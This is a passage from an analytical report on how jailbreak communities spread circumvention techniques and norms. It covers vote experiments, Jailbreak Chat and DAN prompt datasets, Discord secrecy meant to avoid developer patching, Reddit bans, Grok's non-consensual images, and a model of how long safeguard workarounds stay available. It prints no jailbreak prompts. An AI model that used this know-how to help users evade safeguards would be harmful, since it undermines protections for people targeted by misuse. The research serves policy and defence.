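The chance that the first two members are both wrong is 9%, and the chance that they are both right is 49%. If they disagree, the process in effect starts again, so in the long run the group settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. One person deciding alone would be wrong more often, but if 100 members had all posted their evidence, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

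A cascade like this is also easy to break. If the third member described their contrary evidence instead of agreeing, a fourth member who also had contrary evidence would be undecided and would follow their own evidence.

The result depends on how undecided people choose and what members believe at the start. If undecided people copied the previous speaker, a single opinion would be enough to start a cascade. But a third member who started out 90% sure that the jailbreak was unacceptable would put the chance that it was acceptable at only 21% after hearing the same two opinions and weighing the same private evidence. People with firm views on safeguards are therefore harder to draw into a cascade than newcomers who have none.

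### Errors that users can check

Users can test whether a jailbreak works by trying it. This usually takes a minute or two, and the result does not depend on how many people recommended it. Everyone who tries it gets fresh evidence, so a false claim that it works tends not to last.

Members will find it much harder to check whether using a jailbreak is acceptable than whether it works. The obvious evidence is what other members say and do, and they may be copying one another. Members could ask each other privately or hold an anonymous poll, but people rarely do this before upvoting. Mistaken beliefs about what the community approves of can therefore last longer than mistaken beliefs about whether a jailbreak works.

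A mistaken belief about what a forum rewards can become true. If enough members wrongly believe that the forum approves of a certain jailbreak, they will praise it to fit in, and the next newcomer will see real praise. But a belief that the jailbreak harms nobody does not become true because many people repeat it.

One objection is that an output can look successful but be wrong. A chatbot may produce fluent instructions with a serious mistake or a missing essential step, and a user without expert knowledge will not notice. The reply may also be partial compliance, a vague answer that hides a refusal. When users say a jailbreak works, they often mean only that the model did not refuse.

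The objection limits the argument but doesn't defeat it. Anyone can judge whether a chatbot has written the gory scene they asked for, but very few people can judge an answer about chemistry, and most of those who ask for one will never test it. For technical requests, users may copy others' opinions about whether a jailbreak works almost as much as they copy opinions about whether it is acceptable, although they can still see at once whether the model refused.

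### Song charts

Researchers studying popularity can usually observe only one course of events. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) overcame this by running the same process several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands, which participants could listen to, rate and download.

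One group chose without seeing other people's choices, and the researchers used its downloads to measure each song's quality. They randomly assigned the other participants to eight separate "worlds", where people could see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

In all eight worlds, the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. They also made success harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The effects on popularity and predictability were both stronger in a second experiment, where the songs appeared in order of popularity instead of in a random grid.

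*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants in a similar music market, in which the researchers reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs, the false popularity or unpopularity became real over time.

Jailbreak Chat also listed its entries by popularity, so an early lead may have helped some jailbreaks there. But *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the first music data and found that other people's choices affected which songs participants tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Krumme and colleagues conclude that the counts informed participants but did not pressure them to conform.

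This makes the song market a better model for techniques than for norms. A high ranking leads users to try a jailbreak and see for themselves whether it works, much as they would listen to a highly ranked song and judge it. They have no similar way to test whether jailbreaking is acceptable.

### A single false vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how a comment's existing votes affect later ones on a large, unnamed news discussion site. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments a false upvote or a false downvote and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the next person to see a falsely upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than an untouched one. Falsely upvoted comments also had final ratings that were 25% higher on average.

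False downvotes had no such lasting effect. According to the review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they attracted more downvotes but even more upvotes, as if readers were trying to correct an injustice.

A false upvote might have changed people's opinions or attracted people who were more generous with upvotes. The researchers could examine this because they followed the same users over time. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the researchers found little evidence that different people voted, while the same kinds of users gave a larger share of upvotes. He concludes that changed opinions explained at least part of the effect.

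In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar test on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. They gave random votes to posts and comments, some immediately and some up to an hour later, and recorded the scores four days afterwards.

| Where the false vote went | Effect of an upvote on the average final score | Effect of a downvote on the average final score |
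|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | 25% higher | No clear change |
| Posts on Reddit | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments on Reddit | No clear change | 37% lower |

The sites ordered their content differently, which may explain some of the contrast. On Reddit, a vote also moves a post up or down the page, so a downvoted comment may sink before anyone can offset the downvote. The unnamed site sorted its comments by time, so its results are better evidence that a vote changes what people think and not just what they see. The Reddit averages also depend heavily on a few posts with very high scores.

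On the unnamed site, false upvotes led to further upvotes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about IT, economics, general news or "fun". A post containing a jailbreak seems closest to IT or fun, while an argument about whether AI companies have any right to refuse requests looks more like politics. Votes may therefore have more influence on a forum's opinion of safeguards than on its choice of jailbreaks, though nobody has tested this.

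### Hearing it from several people

A rumour or a cold often needs only one contact to spread. Other things spread by complex contagion, where people usually need to see several adopters before they join in. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested how the need for several adopters affects which route through a population works best.

The study placed 1,528 people in artificial online communities and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". When someone registered for a new health forum, their buddies received an email about it. In half of the communities, a person's buddies were often buddies with each other, so members tended to receive several messages from the same cluster. In the other half, the links were random and spanned the whole community. News spreads quickly through random links because they reach new people,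 but the same person rarely receives the same message twice.

Registration reached 54% of people in the clustered communities and 38% in the random ones, and spread more than four times as fast in the clustered ones. A second message made people significantly more likely to register than the first alone, and a third added a little more. Centola assigned participants to their positions at random, so similar people choosing one another as friends cannot explain the result.

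Registering for a health forum breaks no rules and carries no risk, so people probably need at least as much reassurance before they risk losing an account.

Complex contagion may help explain why jailbreak techniques and norms can spread separately. Someone can learn a technique from a single stranger, but probably needs several people to confirm that jailbreaking is normal before believing it. That belief should spread best in tight groups whose members keep hearing the same opinion.

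Reddit is not a tight-knit group. Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9% of comments there replied to someone the commenter had never replied to before. But a Reddit reader can see twenty jailbreakers on one page, which may provide reassurance similar to that of a close group. We don't know whether twenty strangers have as much influence as three friends. The answer would help show whether a large public forum or a small private chat does more to spread contempt for safeguards.

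### How large a minority has to be

A determined minority can sometimes change what everyone else does. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the researchers paired members at random, showed each pair a picture of a face and asked both partners to type a name for it. Partners earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name.

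The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other participants switched in all five. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate seems to have made the difference between failure and success.

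This figure does not imply that circumvention is about to become normal among British chatbot users, a quarter of whom had tried to get past a refusal. The confederates used the new name every time, whereas about half of those users had tried only once.

Centola and colleagues also say that the tipping point is not always 25%. Their model predicts a lower one when people remember fewer past encounters and a slightly higher one when they are attached to the old convention. The participants were paid to agree on what to call a face and had no reason to care which name they chose. People care more about whether a company may refuse their requests, and forum members don't lose money each time they disagree with the majority.

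*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports other estimates of the minority needed to change a convention, ranging from 3.5% to 40%. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) offers one explanation for this range. In its model, people interact in groups instead of pairs, and the minority needed can be very small if people are only slightly inclined to change their views. Group size also has a complicated effect on the result. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes tipping points as a robust finding but their level as sensitive to how people are connected and how they think.

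There is good reason to expect tipping points in some communities, but not at any particular percentage. In online forums, it is also unclear whether the percentage would be of registered members, regular readers or people who post.

### Votes on Jailbreak Chat

Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's website, left the most direct record of jailbreakers influencing one another. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) recovered 188 archived copies of its voting data from 26 February to 27 December 2023. After removing entries that did not suit their study, they had 76 jailbreaks, with upvotes and downvotes for each over time. New jailbreaks overtook old favourites during the year.

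Visitors voted on whether a jailbreak worked, so the totals are some evidence of perceived effectiveness but very little evidence of approval. Someone who thought a jailbreak was irresponsible could still upvote it to report that it worked.

Jailbreak Chat listed jailbreaks by net votes, as the second song experiment did with downloads. A popular jailbreak was easier to find, so more people tried it and some of them voted for it. But a jailbreak that worked would also have collected votes if every visitor had tested it alone. We can't tell from the record how much of a jailbreak's vote count came from its visibility and how much from its effectiveness. Salganik and colleagues could separate these effects only because they had eight worlds and a group that chose independently, whereas Jailbreak Chat had one list that everybody saw.

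Piet and colleagues built the dataset to test jailbreak detectors, and some of their choices make it less useful for studying imitation. They ignored all votes before the day a jailbreak reached its highest total, which removes the period when people might have been copying one another. They also had no record of which jailbreaks people used, so they simulated ten uses a day. For half of these uses, they chose jailbreaks in proportion to net votes, and for the other half, in proportion to how fast votes were rising. Any signs of imitation in the simulated uses would therefore come from the researchers' own assumptions.

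The archived copies still contain the early votes, so a researcher could check whether jailbreaks that happened to get a few votes on their first day did better than similar ones that did not. A difference would be suggestive, but better jailbreaks are also more likely to get early votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor solved this problem by assigning votes at random.

### Cheating among players

Cheating in online games resembles jailbreaking. Players use unauthorised software to get around a company's rules, the company bans some of the players, and other people supply new software. Game companies also keep far better records of who met whom than any jailbreak forum does.

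Several studies use data from Steam, a platform where people buy games and list their friends. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* covers more than 12 million players, over 700,000 of whom were marked as cheaters on their profiles. Honest players with more cheating friends were more likely to become cheaters later. Imitation would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency for people inclined to cheat to befriend one another.

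In *Bad Apples Spoil the Fun*, Zuo, Gandy and colleagues (2016) followed 167,432 Steam users in 26 games for 32 days. They looked at who had played in the same match, since players often meet strangers there. In one analysis, meeting two cheaters who had not yet been punished was linked to an increase in cheating ten times as large as meeting one. The link was weaker for players who had met three.

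The jump from one to two looks like complex contagion, but the estimate is an upper limit. Zuo and colleagues assumed that cheaters had cheated in every match before their ban and that everyone they played with had noticed. Steam also delays its bans, so the researchers had to guess who had cheated first. Frequent players also meet more cheaters and may start cheating for other reasons.

*Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (Kim and Tsvetkova, 2020) comes closest to isolating influence. Kim and Tsvetkova studied more than a million matches of PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, a shooting game in which up to 100 players fight until one player or team is left. The game chooses opponents at random, so similar people cannot seek one another out as opponents. They counted how often players started cheating after watching cheaters or being killed by them, then compared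 these counts with those from alternative versions of the matches that kept the same teams and pattern of encounters.

A study of cheating in online games found signs of contagion only among players who had repeatedly watched cheaters and repeatedly been killed by them. A player killed by a cheater has a grievance and may take it out on the next opponent. Jailbreakers do not defeat other chatbot users in this way, so an important part of the mechanism is missing in their case. This gives reason to doubt that people start jailbreaking just because they see others do it, although watching a stranger cheat in a match is a much weaker experience than spending months in a forum that applauds jailbreaking.

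When people choose their own friends, researchers can try to separate influence from similarity by repeatedly recording both friendships and behaviour. *The co-evolution of social networks and health-related behaviors in university students* did this over two years. It attributed 65% of the similarity between friends' drinking to influence, but found that similarity in consumption of sugary drinks came mainly from students choosing friends like themselves. Because the balance differed so much between two kinds of drink, researchers cannot assume what it is for jailbreaking. A comparable study of a jailbreak community would need data on what members thought of safeguards before they joined.

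### The Grok images

In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. These requests were easy to imitate because Grok's output on X was public by default. A user could see what others had asked for, see that it had worked and make a similar request straight away.

The demand existed before the wave, however. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media, who had been following a Telegram group for a couple of years. Its members looked for ways around the safeguards of AI image tools and used the tools mostly to harass women. Some of the people making requests on X may have come from groups like this and needed no example to follow.

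Grok's separate app and website did not make images public unless a user shared the link. Wired reviewed about 1,200 such links, along with material indexed by Google or posted on a deepfake pornography forum, and found videos far more explicit than the images on X. People evidently made the worst material without a public audience, though a sample drawn partly from a pornography forum is weak evidence of what most private users do.

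A daily count of public requests could measure how fast the wave grew, but not whether users were copying one another. Requests would also climb if many people discovered the feature in the same week or learned about it from the news. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to start with users who had not yet made a request, then compare those who had seen such images in their feeds with similar users who had not. X could do this with its own records. Where Grok granted a request at once, the user needed no jailbreak, so part of the wave concerns how public misuse spreads rather than how people learn to defeat a safeguard.

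On 3 January, X warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. The warning expressed disapproval publicly, where users could also see other people still making requests. If requests fell afterwards, the warning might have changed what users thought they could get away with, or Grok might have started refusing more. The number of requests alone would not show which had happened, but also counting how many Grok refused would help.

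## How jailbreaks move between platforms and what bans change

Votes and imitation shape opinion within a forum, but many jailbreakers use several sites and copy posts between them. The company that runs a site can also close a forum. Researchers recorded in some detail how people passed jailbreaks between sites in 2023, but they do not seem to have measured what happens when a jailbreak forum closes. Most of the evidence on bans therefore comes from Reddit forums known for racism, misogyny or contempt for fat people.

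### Where people shared jailbreaks in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts for *Do Anything Now*, all shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. The table adds up their counts by type of platform.

| Where people posted | Jailbreaks | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Three Reddit forums | 425 | 30% |
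| Six servers on the chat platform Discord | 469 | 33% |
| Three websites for publishing prompts | 509 | 36% |
| Two existing datasets | 2 | Under 1% |

These totals depend on where the researchers looked, so they don't measure how much jailbreaking each platform hosted overall. The researchers found the Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 largest results, which left out any server not listed there. People also shared jailbreaks outside specialist forums. The general forum r/ChatGPT, with 2.3 million accounts, supplied 176, compared with 225 from r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

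Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (79%) shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared about nine jailbreaks each. If none appeared twice, that would be roughly 250 jailbreaks, or 18% of the collection. The most prolific account shared 36 across three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Someone who belongs to several servers can also pass on one group's opinions to another, although Shen and colleagues tracked only the text of the jailbreaks.

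To trace the texts, the researchers measured how many single-character changes would turn one jailbreak into another, linked pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to sort the linked texts into 131 clusters. They call these clusters of similar texts "communities", though the term doesn't refer to groups of people. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine jailbreaks. On average, two accounts shared the jailbreaks in each small cluster, on two sources over 42 days. The larger clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

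Shen and colleagues suggest that users spread a jailbreak widely once it proves effective. This is plausible because comments under the posts were often about whether a jailbreak worked. But a cluster with more texts also has more chances to appear in more places, so some of this pattern would arise even if people copied jailbreaks at random. The method also misses cases where someone took an idea from one site and rewrote it completely for another.

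### Delays and secrecy

New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest large cluster began on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants started to appear in other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later.

One cluster spread much more slowly. It began on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments in which members asked one another not to post the jailbreaks on public platforms, to avoid detection. The researchers therefore think the delay may have been deliberate.

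Jailbreakers on Reddit also grew suspicious that OpenAI's staff were watching the forum and patching jailbreaks as they rose to the top, according to Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT*, from early 2023. If they were right, each upvote helped both other users and OpenAI find a jailbreak.

The requests on Discord seem to reflect a norm of sharing with other members and keeping outsiders from finding out. Pliny the Liberator also withheld a method in 2026, but he said this was because of the threat of bans on models, whereas the Discord members wanted to avoid notice. The Discord members' secrecy seems to have lasted more than three months, but this is a single case, from a server the researchers could see into, and they cannot have seen into the most secretive ones. Other clusters that started on Discord also spread slowly, but that may have been for other reasons,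 such as members not using Reddit.

### The move to websites

From December 2022 to August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks. From September on, websites supplied more than 75%. Most of the websites' jailbreaks came from FlowGPT, where people publish and search for prompts. Two of the newer large clusters appeared nowhere else. Shen and colleagues reported the problem to FlowGPT, whose security team began an investigation.

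The shift is probably real but smaller than it looks. The researchers stopped collecting from Reddit at the end of November 2023, nearly a month before they stopped collecting from Discord. Three of the six Discord servers also have no prompts in the collection after September. Their members may have moved to FlowGPT or, just as likely, to Discord servers the researchers were not monitoring.

According to Shen and colleagues, users had begun to package jailbreaks with models and offer them as services on these websites, while the forums served more to promote these services. A packaged jailbreak is easier to use, and its users don't have to visit the forums or read members' complaints about censorship and clumsy refusals.

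### Who uses which platform now

The 2023 data describe an early stage. In 2026, Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, published a newer account by Ryan Aliapoulios, who discussed the findings in an interview for IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. He said jailbreaking was once "a niche community interest", but each platform now has its own role. People discover methods on the anonymous message board 4chan, work on them together on Discord, sell them on the messaging service Telegram and promote them on X, often with links to Discord. Aliapoulios said the point about X was his own interpretation, not something he had measured.

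Discord seems to have kept the role it had in 2023, when the most persistent jailbreaker spent months refining their texts there. Shen and colleagues did not collect data from 4chan or Telegram, so comparing their findings with Open Measures' account cannot show whether jailbreakers have moved to those platforms or were there all along. Reddit has no role in Open Measures' account, perhaps because Reddit had closed its largest jailbreak forum by then, or perhaps because Open Measures focuses mostly on fringe platforms. Open Measures' interest in cybercrime probably also makes selling look more central than it is for most jailbreakers. Aliapoulios acknowledged that criminals are hard to identify, because breaking a developer's rules can be legal and harmless.

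Groups whose main interest isn't jailbreaking also trade advice on chatbots. One example is "sovereign citizens", who believe that ordinary law does not bind them. According to GNET, a research network that studies how extremists use technology, they share prompts on X and Telegram, split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, and coordinate ways to get the answers they want, which may or may not involve jailbreaks. GNET also describes 4chan as a hub for advice on using generative AI to make sexual images of people without their consent.

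The Telegram group that Emanuel Maiberg followed for 404 Media had the same purpose. A shared use for the images held the group together, and it didn't need any particular company's product. Maiberg observed that some companies prevent this abuse better than others, so members had good reason to try whichever tool had the weakest safeguards. A hobbyist who enjoys the challenge of getting past safeguards might instead prefer the tool with the strongest ones.

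Maiberg called such images "the cost of doing business" with AI image generators. Pixel Envy disputes this, arguing that product design matters a great deal. A generator that accepts any text lets people experiment until they find a weakness, unlike a tool that only removes objects from photographs. A group can trade tips only if the product leaves something to discover, which also suggests a limit to what any platform can achieve by closing groups. Apple and Google removed several "nudify" apps from their stores over two years, but in January 2026 both still offered the apps for X and Grok, which people were using to make similar images.

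### The ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak

r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb. One user said members had no warning. The notice that replaced the forum cited only Rule 8, which usually covers interfering with the normal use of Reddit. Some users guessed that Reddit feared certain posts might disrupt its agreements to supply data to AI companies, but they had no evidence.

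*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises a Wired investigation into a Reddit thread where people exchanged ways to make Google's Gemini undress women in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, and another supplied it. Reddit removed the request and the image after Wired pointed them out. A spokesperson said that the site's rules prohibit intimate images made without consent and that Reddit had banned the forum. Mwende does not name the forum, but the subject and timing both fit r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

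If it was the same forum, Reddit could have explained the ban by citing a widely recognised harm, and many members would probably have agreed. Reddit did roughly this in February 2018, when it closed r/deepfakes, a forum for fake pornography made with machine learning. The forum had more than 91,000 subscribers, according to The Week's *Deepfakes*. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) quotes Reddit's statement that it had rewritten its rules on involuntary pornography and would ban communities focused on it. Members of r/deepfakes might have disliked the decision but could tell what Reddit objected to, whereas a member of r/ChatGPTJailbreak who had only ever asked for gory fiction could not tell whether Reddit objected to jailbreaks, the images or something else.

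*r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, a post on the small blog RoboRhythms, argues that the cited rule does not match what members were doing and that the ban was a display of power. It also claims that open forums expose weaknesses developers need to know about, that people will keep jailbreaking in places where nobody can observe them, and that public discussion lets users "challenge bad ideas". This is one writer's opinion, and nobody has surveyed the members.

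The objection about the rule is fair. The claim that open discussion corrects bad behaviour is harder to accept after the Wired investigation, because the user who asked for a bikini picture received one in public, and Reddit removed it only after a journalist complained. Some of the members' activity surely continued elsewhere, but that alone does not make a ban pointless. It also matters how many people continue and how many new people join them.

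### X's new terms

X changed its terms of service at about the same time. PiunikaWeb reported that Pliny had noticed the version due to take effect on 15 January 2026 prohibited "jailbreaking" and other ways of overriding safety controls with prompts. Users who broke this rule could lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb said the two decisions looked like part of a coordinated effort by the platforms. The timing is the main evidence for that, but companies often react to the same bad publicity without consulting one another. In 2018, Twitter and other sites banned deepfakes shortly before Reddit did.

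Few users probably learned about the change from X itself. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), its summary for users, mentions "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" but does not use the word jailbreaking. It does state that users are responsible for their prompts and for what the system produces. A rule can discourage people only if they know about it, and a member who reads Pliny's posts would have heard about this one from someone with good reason to mock it.

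The rule also seems to apply more clearly to jailbreak attempts on X's own services, such as Grok, than to posts about another company's chatbot. That may be why Open Measures still described X in 2026 as a place to promote jailbreaks. X may also have rarely enforced the rule, and there are no public figures on how many accounts it has closed for jailbreaking.

### Where the members went

PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were filling up with people from Reddit and that some users were moving their jailbreaks to decentralised platforms. It gave no numbers and published the article within hours of the ban, while people were still discovering that the forum was gone. First-day sign-ups are weak evidence of who was still on the new servers a month later.

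A forum with the same name exists on Lemmy, according to URLert, a service that classifies websites. Lemmy is software for running Reddit-style forums, and because anyone can host a copy, no single company can close them all. The forum may predate the ban, though, and it may have few users.

Other closed forums have produced lasting successors. *Community fission*, a lecture on groups that left Reddit, describes how the moderators of r/GenderCritical opened a new site, Ovarit, a month after Reddit banned the forum in 2020. The lecture quotes an early report that Ovarit had gathered more than 1,600 users and nearly 15,000 comments within weeks, although people needed an invitation to join. Ovarit announced that it was closing in April 2025. The r/GenderCritical moderators could tell members where to go. If Reddit gave the moderators of r/ChatGPTJailbreak no warning, they had no chance to post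 a new address before the forum disappeared, and its members probably scattered more than r/GenderCritical's did.

### Evidence from quarantines

Reddit can also quarantine a forum instead of closing it. Visitors to a quarantined forum see a warning and must choose to continue, and the forum no longer appears in Reddit's search results, recommendations or list of popular posts. Reddit says it uses quarantines to stop people from coming across offensive material by accident, and to give members a reason to behave better before it resorts to a ban.

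*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studies two large forums that Reddit quarantined. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with over 250,000 subscribers, in September 2018, and r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum with over 750,000, in June 2019. The researchers analysed more than 85 million posts and comments from the six months before and the six months after each quarantine. They compared each forum with 100 others to allow for changes across Reddit.

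| What the researchers measured | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of new users | 79.5% lower | 58% lower |
| Activity of existing users | 52.4% lower | 3.8% higher (possibly chance) |
| Misogynistic or racist language | Little change | Little change |

Far fewer newcomers arrived at these two forums after they were quarantined, so on balance the quarantines did not backfire. Reactance would predict that a quarantine makes a forum more tempting by making it look forbidden, but that effect seems to have mattered less than the forums being harder to find.

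Existing users, however, kept talking much as before. The researchers measured this by counting hateful words, which is only a rough guide to what people believe. Still, there was little sign that members took the warning as a reason to change, and those in r/The_Donald did not even post less. Reddit banned that forum a year later.

### Evidence from bans

When Reddit closes a forum, its members usually keep their accounts and can post elsewhere on the site. In 2015 Reddit adopted a policy against harassment and banned several forums, including r/fatpeoplehate, which had about 151,000 subscribers, and the racist forum r/CoonTown. Members of r/fatpeoplehate created replacements, and Reddit quickly banned those too. A study led by Eshwar Chandrasekharan, cited in *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (Thomas, Riehm and colleagues, 2021), found that the users who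 stayed on Reddit after the bans used less hate speech.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues note in the quarantine paper that many r/CoonTown users moved to r/The_Donald, where their posting more than doubled.

A ban reduced hateful language and a quarantine did not, even though bans are supposed to drive people towards something worse. Cialdini's littering experiments suggest an explanation. Users who lose their forum and stay on Reddit have to post among people who mostly disapprove of slurs, so their surroundings change even if their opinions stay the same. A quarantine leaves members among the same people. If this is right, the effect of a ban depends heavily on where people go next, and it should be weakest for those who find a forum like the old one. The researchers did not test this explanation.

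Thomas and colleagues studied how many active users left Reddit altogether after it banned eight forums between 2015 and 2018. They counted users as active if they had posted at least ten times in the previous year, and matched them with similar accounts elsewhere on Reddit to account for people who would have left anyway. Most bans led about 4% to 10% of active users to leave. Earlier studies had found especially large departures but had followed users for only a few weeks.

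These figures concern accounts that stopped posting, so someone who switched to a new account or kept reading without posting would count as having left. The archive covers only Reddit, so it cannot show whether the people who left became more extreme elsewhere or lost interest.

One of the eight forums, r/DarkNetMarkets, is a better comparison for jailbreaking than the hate forums, because its members discussed online markets for illegal goods and had practical reasons to visit. About 3% of its 175,760 subscribers were active by the researchers' definition. The same share of r/ChatGPTJailbreak's members would be about 6,900 people. A ban that drove away 4% to 10% of those active members would remove about 280 to 690 people from Reddit and leave the rest there without a forum of their own.

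### How far this applies to jailbreakers

When a site removes a forum, it removes at least the harm that hate speech does there. Any harm from a jailbreak happens in a private conversation with a chatbot, and anyone who saved a copy can keep using it after the forum closes, until the developer fixes the weakness. Researchers can also roughly measure hatred by counting slurs, but they have no similar list of words for measuring contempt for safeguards.

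The findings on newcomers probably carry over best. The 225 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected from r/ChatGPTJailbreak came from only 183 accounts, about 1% of its members at the time. Nearly everyone else was there to read, comment or ask for help. The few who write jailbreaks usually have copies and contacts and can start again elsewhere, so a ban affects them less than casual readers. It affects users the most if they would have searched Reddit after a refusal and found 229,000 people who could help.

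Users who can't get a jailbreak from Reddit can get the same one from a website, and it will work just as well, whereas a quarantined political forum is hard to replace. A ban would therefore probably reduce the number of people using jailbreaks by less than the 58% and 79.5% falls in new users. It would also have almost no effect on people who rephrase a request and try again, who probably account for much of the circumvention that Grosse and Ebert found in Britain.

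A ban may have more effect on how normal jailbreaking looks. People who browse Reddit for other reasons will see fewer jailbreaks and fewer jokes about refusals, and will have less reason to think that everyone gets around safeguards. The ban could have the opposite effect on former members, because losing a forum without a clear explanation gives them a grievance and supports the argument that companies are censors. The RoboRhythms post predicts that users will start "treating the platform as an adversary", but no one has asked former members whether they did.

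Members who move to private servers also have more reason to keep quiet, as the Discord group did in 2023. Private groups are often smaller and more tightly knit, which probably helps approval of jailbreaking spread, and their members meet fewer outsiders who might object. But hidden groups are harder to join, and a group that never recruits will shrink as members get bored and leave. Researchers have not measured which of these effects is larger for jailbreakers.

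Bans on public forums deprive developers of an easy source of information. Anyone at OpenAI could read r/ChatGPTJailbreak without an invitation, and its members sorted the jailbreaks by popularity. Watching private groups takes more work, but it is often possible. Shen and colleagues got into six Discord servers through a public directory, and Anthropic already monitors messaging platforms. Developers probably most need to see the groups that check who is joining, and those were already hard to watch before Reddit's bans.

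How much developers lose depends on how many weaknesses they used to learn about from Reddit, a number they have not published, and on who still has the jailbreaks. If a ban leaves a method with 200 hobbyists who would otherwise have shown it to 200,000 readers, it has probably prevented some harm, even if the developer now takes longer to learn of it. If the 200 are people like those in the Telegram group, the delay does much more harm, because they will use the method on real women for as long as it works.

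## How sharing affects how long safeguards last

Bans change where people share jailbreaks, but they do not repair the safeguards. A community's norms affect how well a safeguard protects people by influencing how often users find new ways around it, how long each method works and how many others hear about it.

### Methods in circulation

If people find an average of r new methods a month, and each works for an average of L months before the developer blocks it, then an average of rL methods are in circulation at any time. For example, if people find four a month and each lasts half a month, the average is two. All the figures in this calculation are invented.

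The actual number varies from day to day. If new methods appear independently and at a steady rate, the chance that none is available at a given moment is

e^(−rL)

which is 14% when the average is two. If the developer cuts survival to a tenth of a month, or about three days, the average falls to 0.4 and the chance of none rises to 67%.

Those are the odds for a user who looks once, but a patient user can come back every day. Over a period of T months, the methods that work at some point include those already in circulation at the start (rL on average) and those that people find along the way (rT on average). The chance that none works at any point is therefore

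e^(−r(L + T))

| New methods a month | Survival in months | Chance of none at a given moment | Chance of none in a whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 67% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 67% | 30% |

Patching workarounds faster and reducing how often new ones are discovered work equally well against someone who tries once, such as a novelist who wants a gory scene tonight. Faster patching hardly helps against someone who can keep trying for a month, such as a fraudster, because they can wait for the next workaround. Rarer discoveries still make a real difference over that time.

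The assumption of independence is doubtful, because many jailbreaks are variants of one another and a single fix may stop them all. If the four monthly methods arrive as two pairs, and each pair fails together, the average number in circulation is still two, but the chance that there are none at a given moment rises from 14% to 37%. Discoveries also cluster after a new model comes out, when enthusiasts all start testing it. A count of jailbreaks in a forum can therefore make a safeguard look weaker than it is.

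### How norms change the supply

The rate of discovery depends on how many hours people spend searching each month (H) and how many hours a discovery takes on average (E):

r = H / E

Developers can raise E by building better safeguards. Norms mostly affect H. People have more reason to spend time looking for jailbreaks when a forum admires those who find them, or when they feel insulted by a refusal.

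Secrecy raises L, the time a method keeps working, because developers take longer to block a method they have not heard of. Public posting lowers L but lets far more people use the method before it is blocked. Suppose 5% of interested users belong to a private group that finds four methods a month, each of which works for three months. Members have twelve working methods on average and almost never run out, while the other 95% have none. If the group posted every method publicly and all interested users saw them, L might fall to three days. Everyone would then have a working method 33% of the time.

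With these figures, the developer would have to block each public method within about nine hours to keep the average share of users with a working method down to 5%. Publicity therefore usually raises the risk of casual misuse by large numbers of people. It lowers the risk from the private group, because members would have a working method only a third of the time instead of every day.

### The effort needed to break a current model

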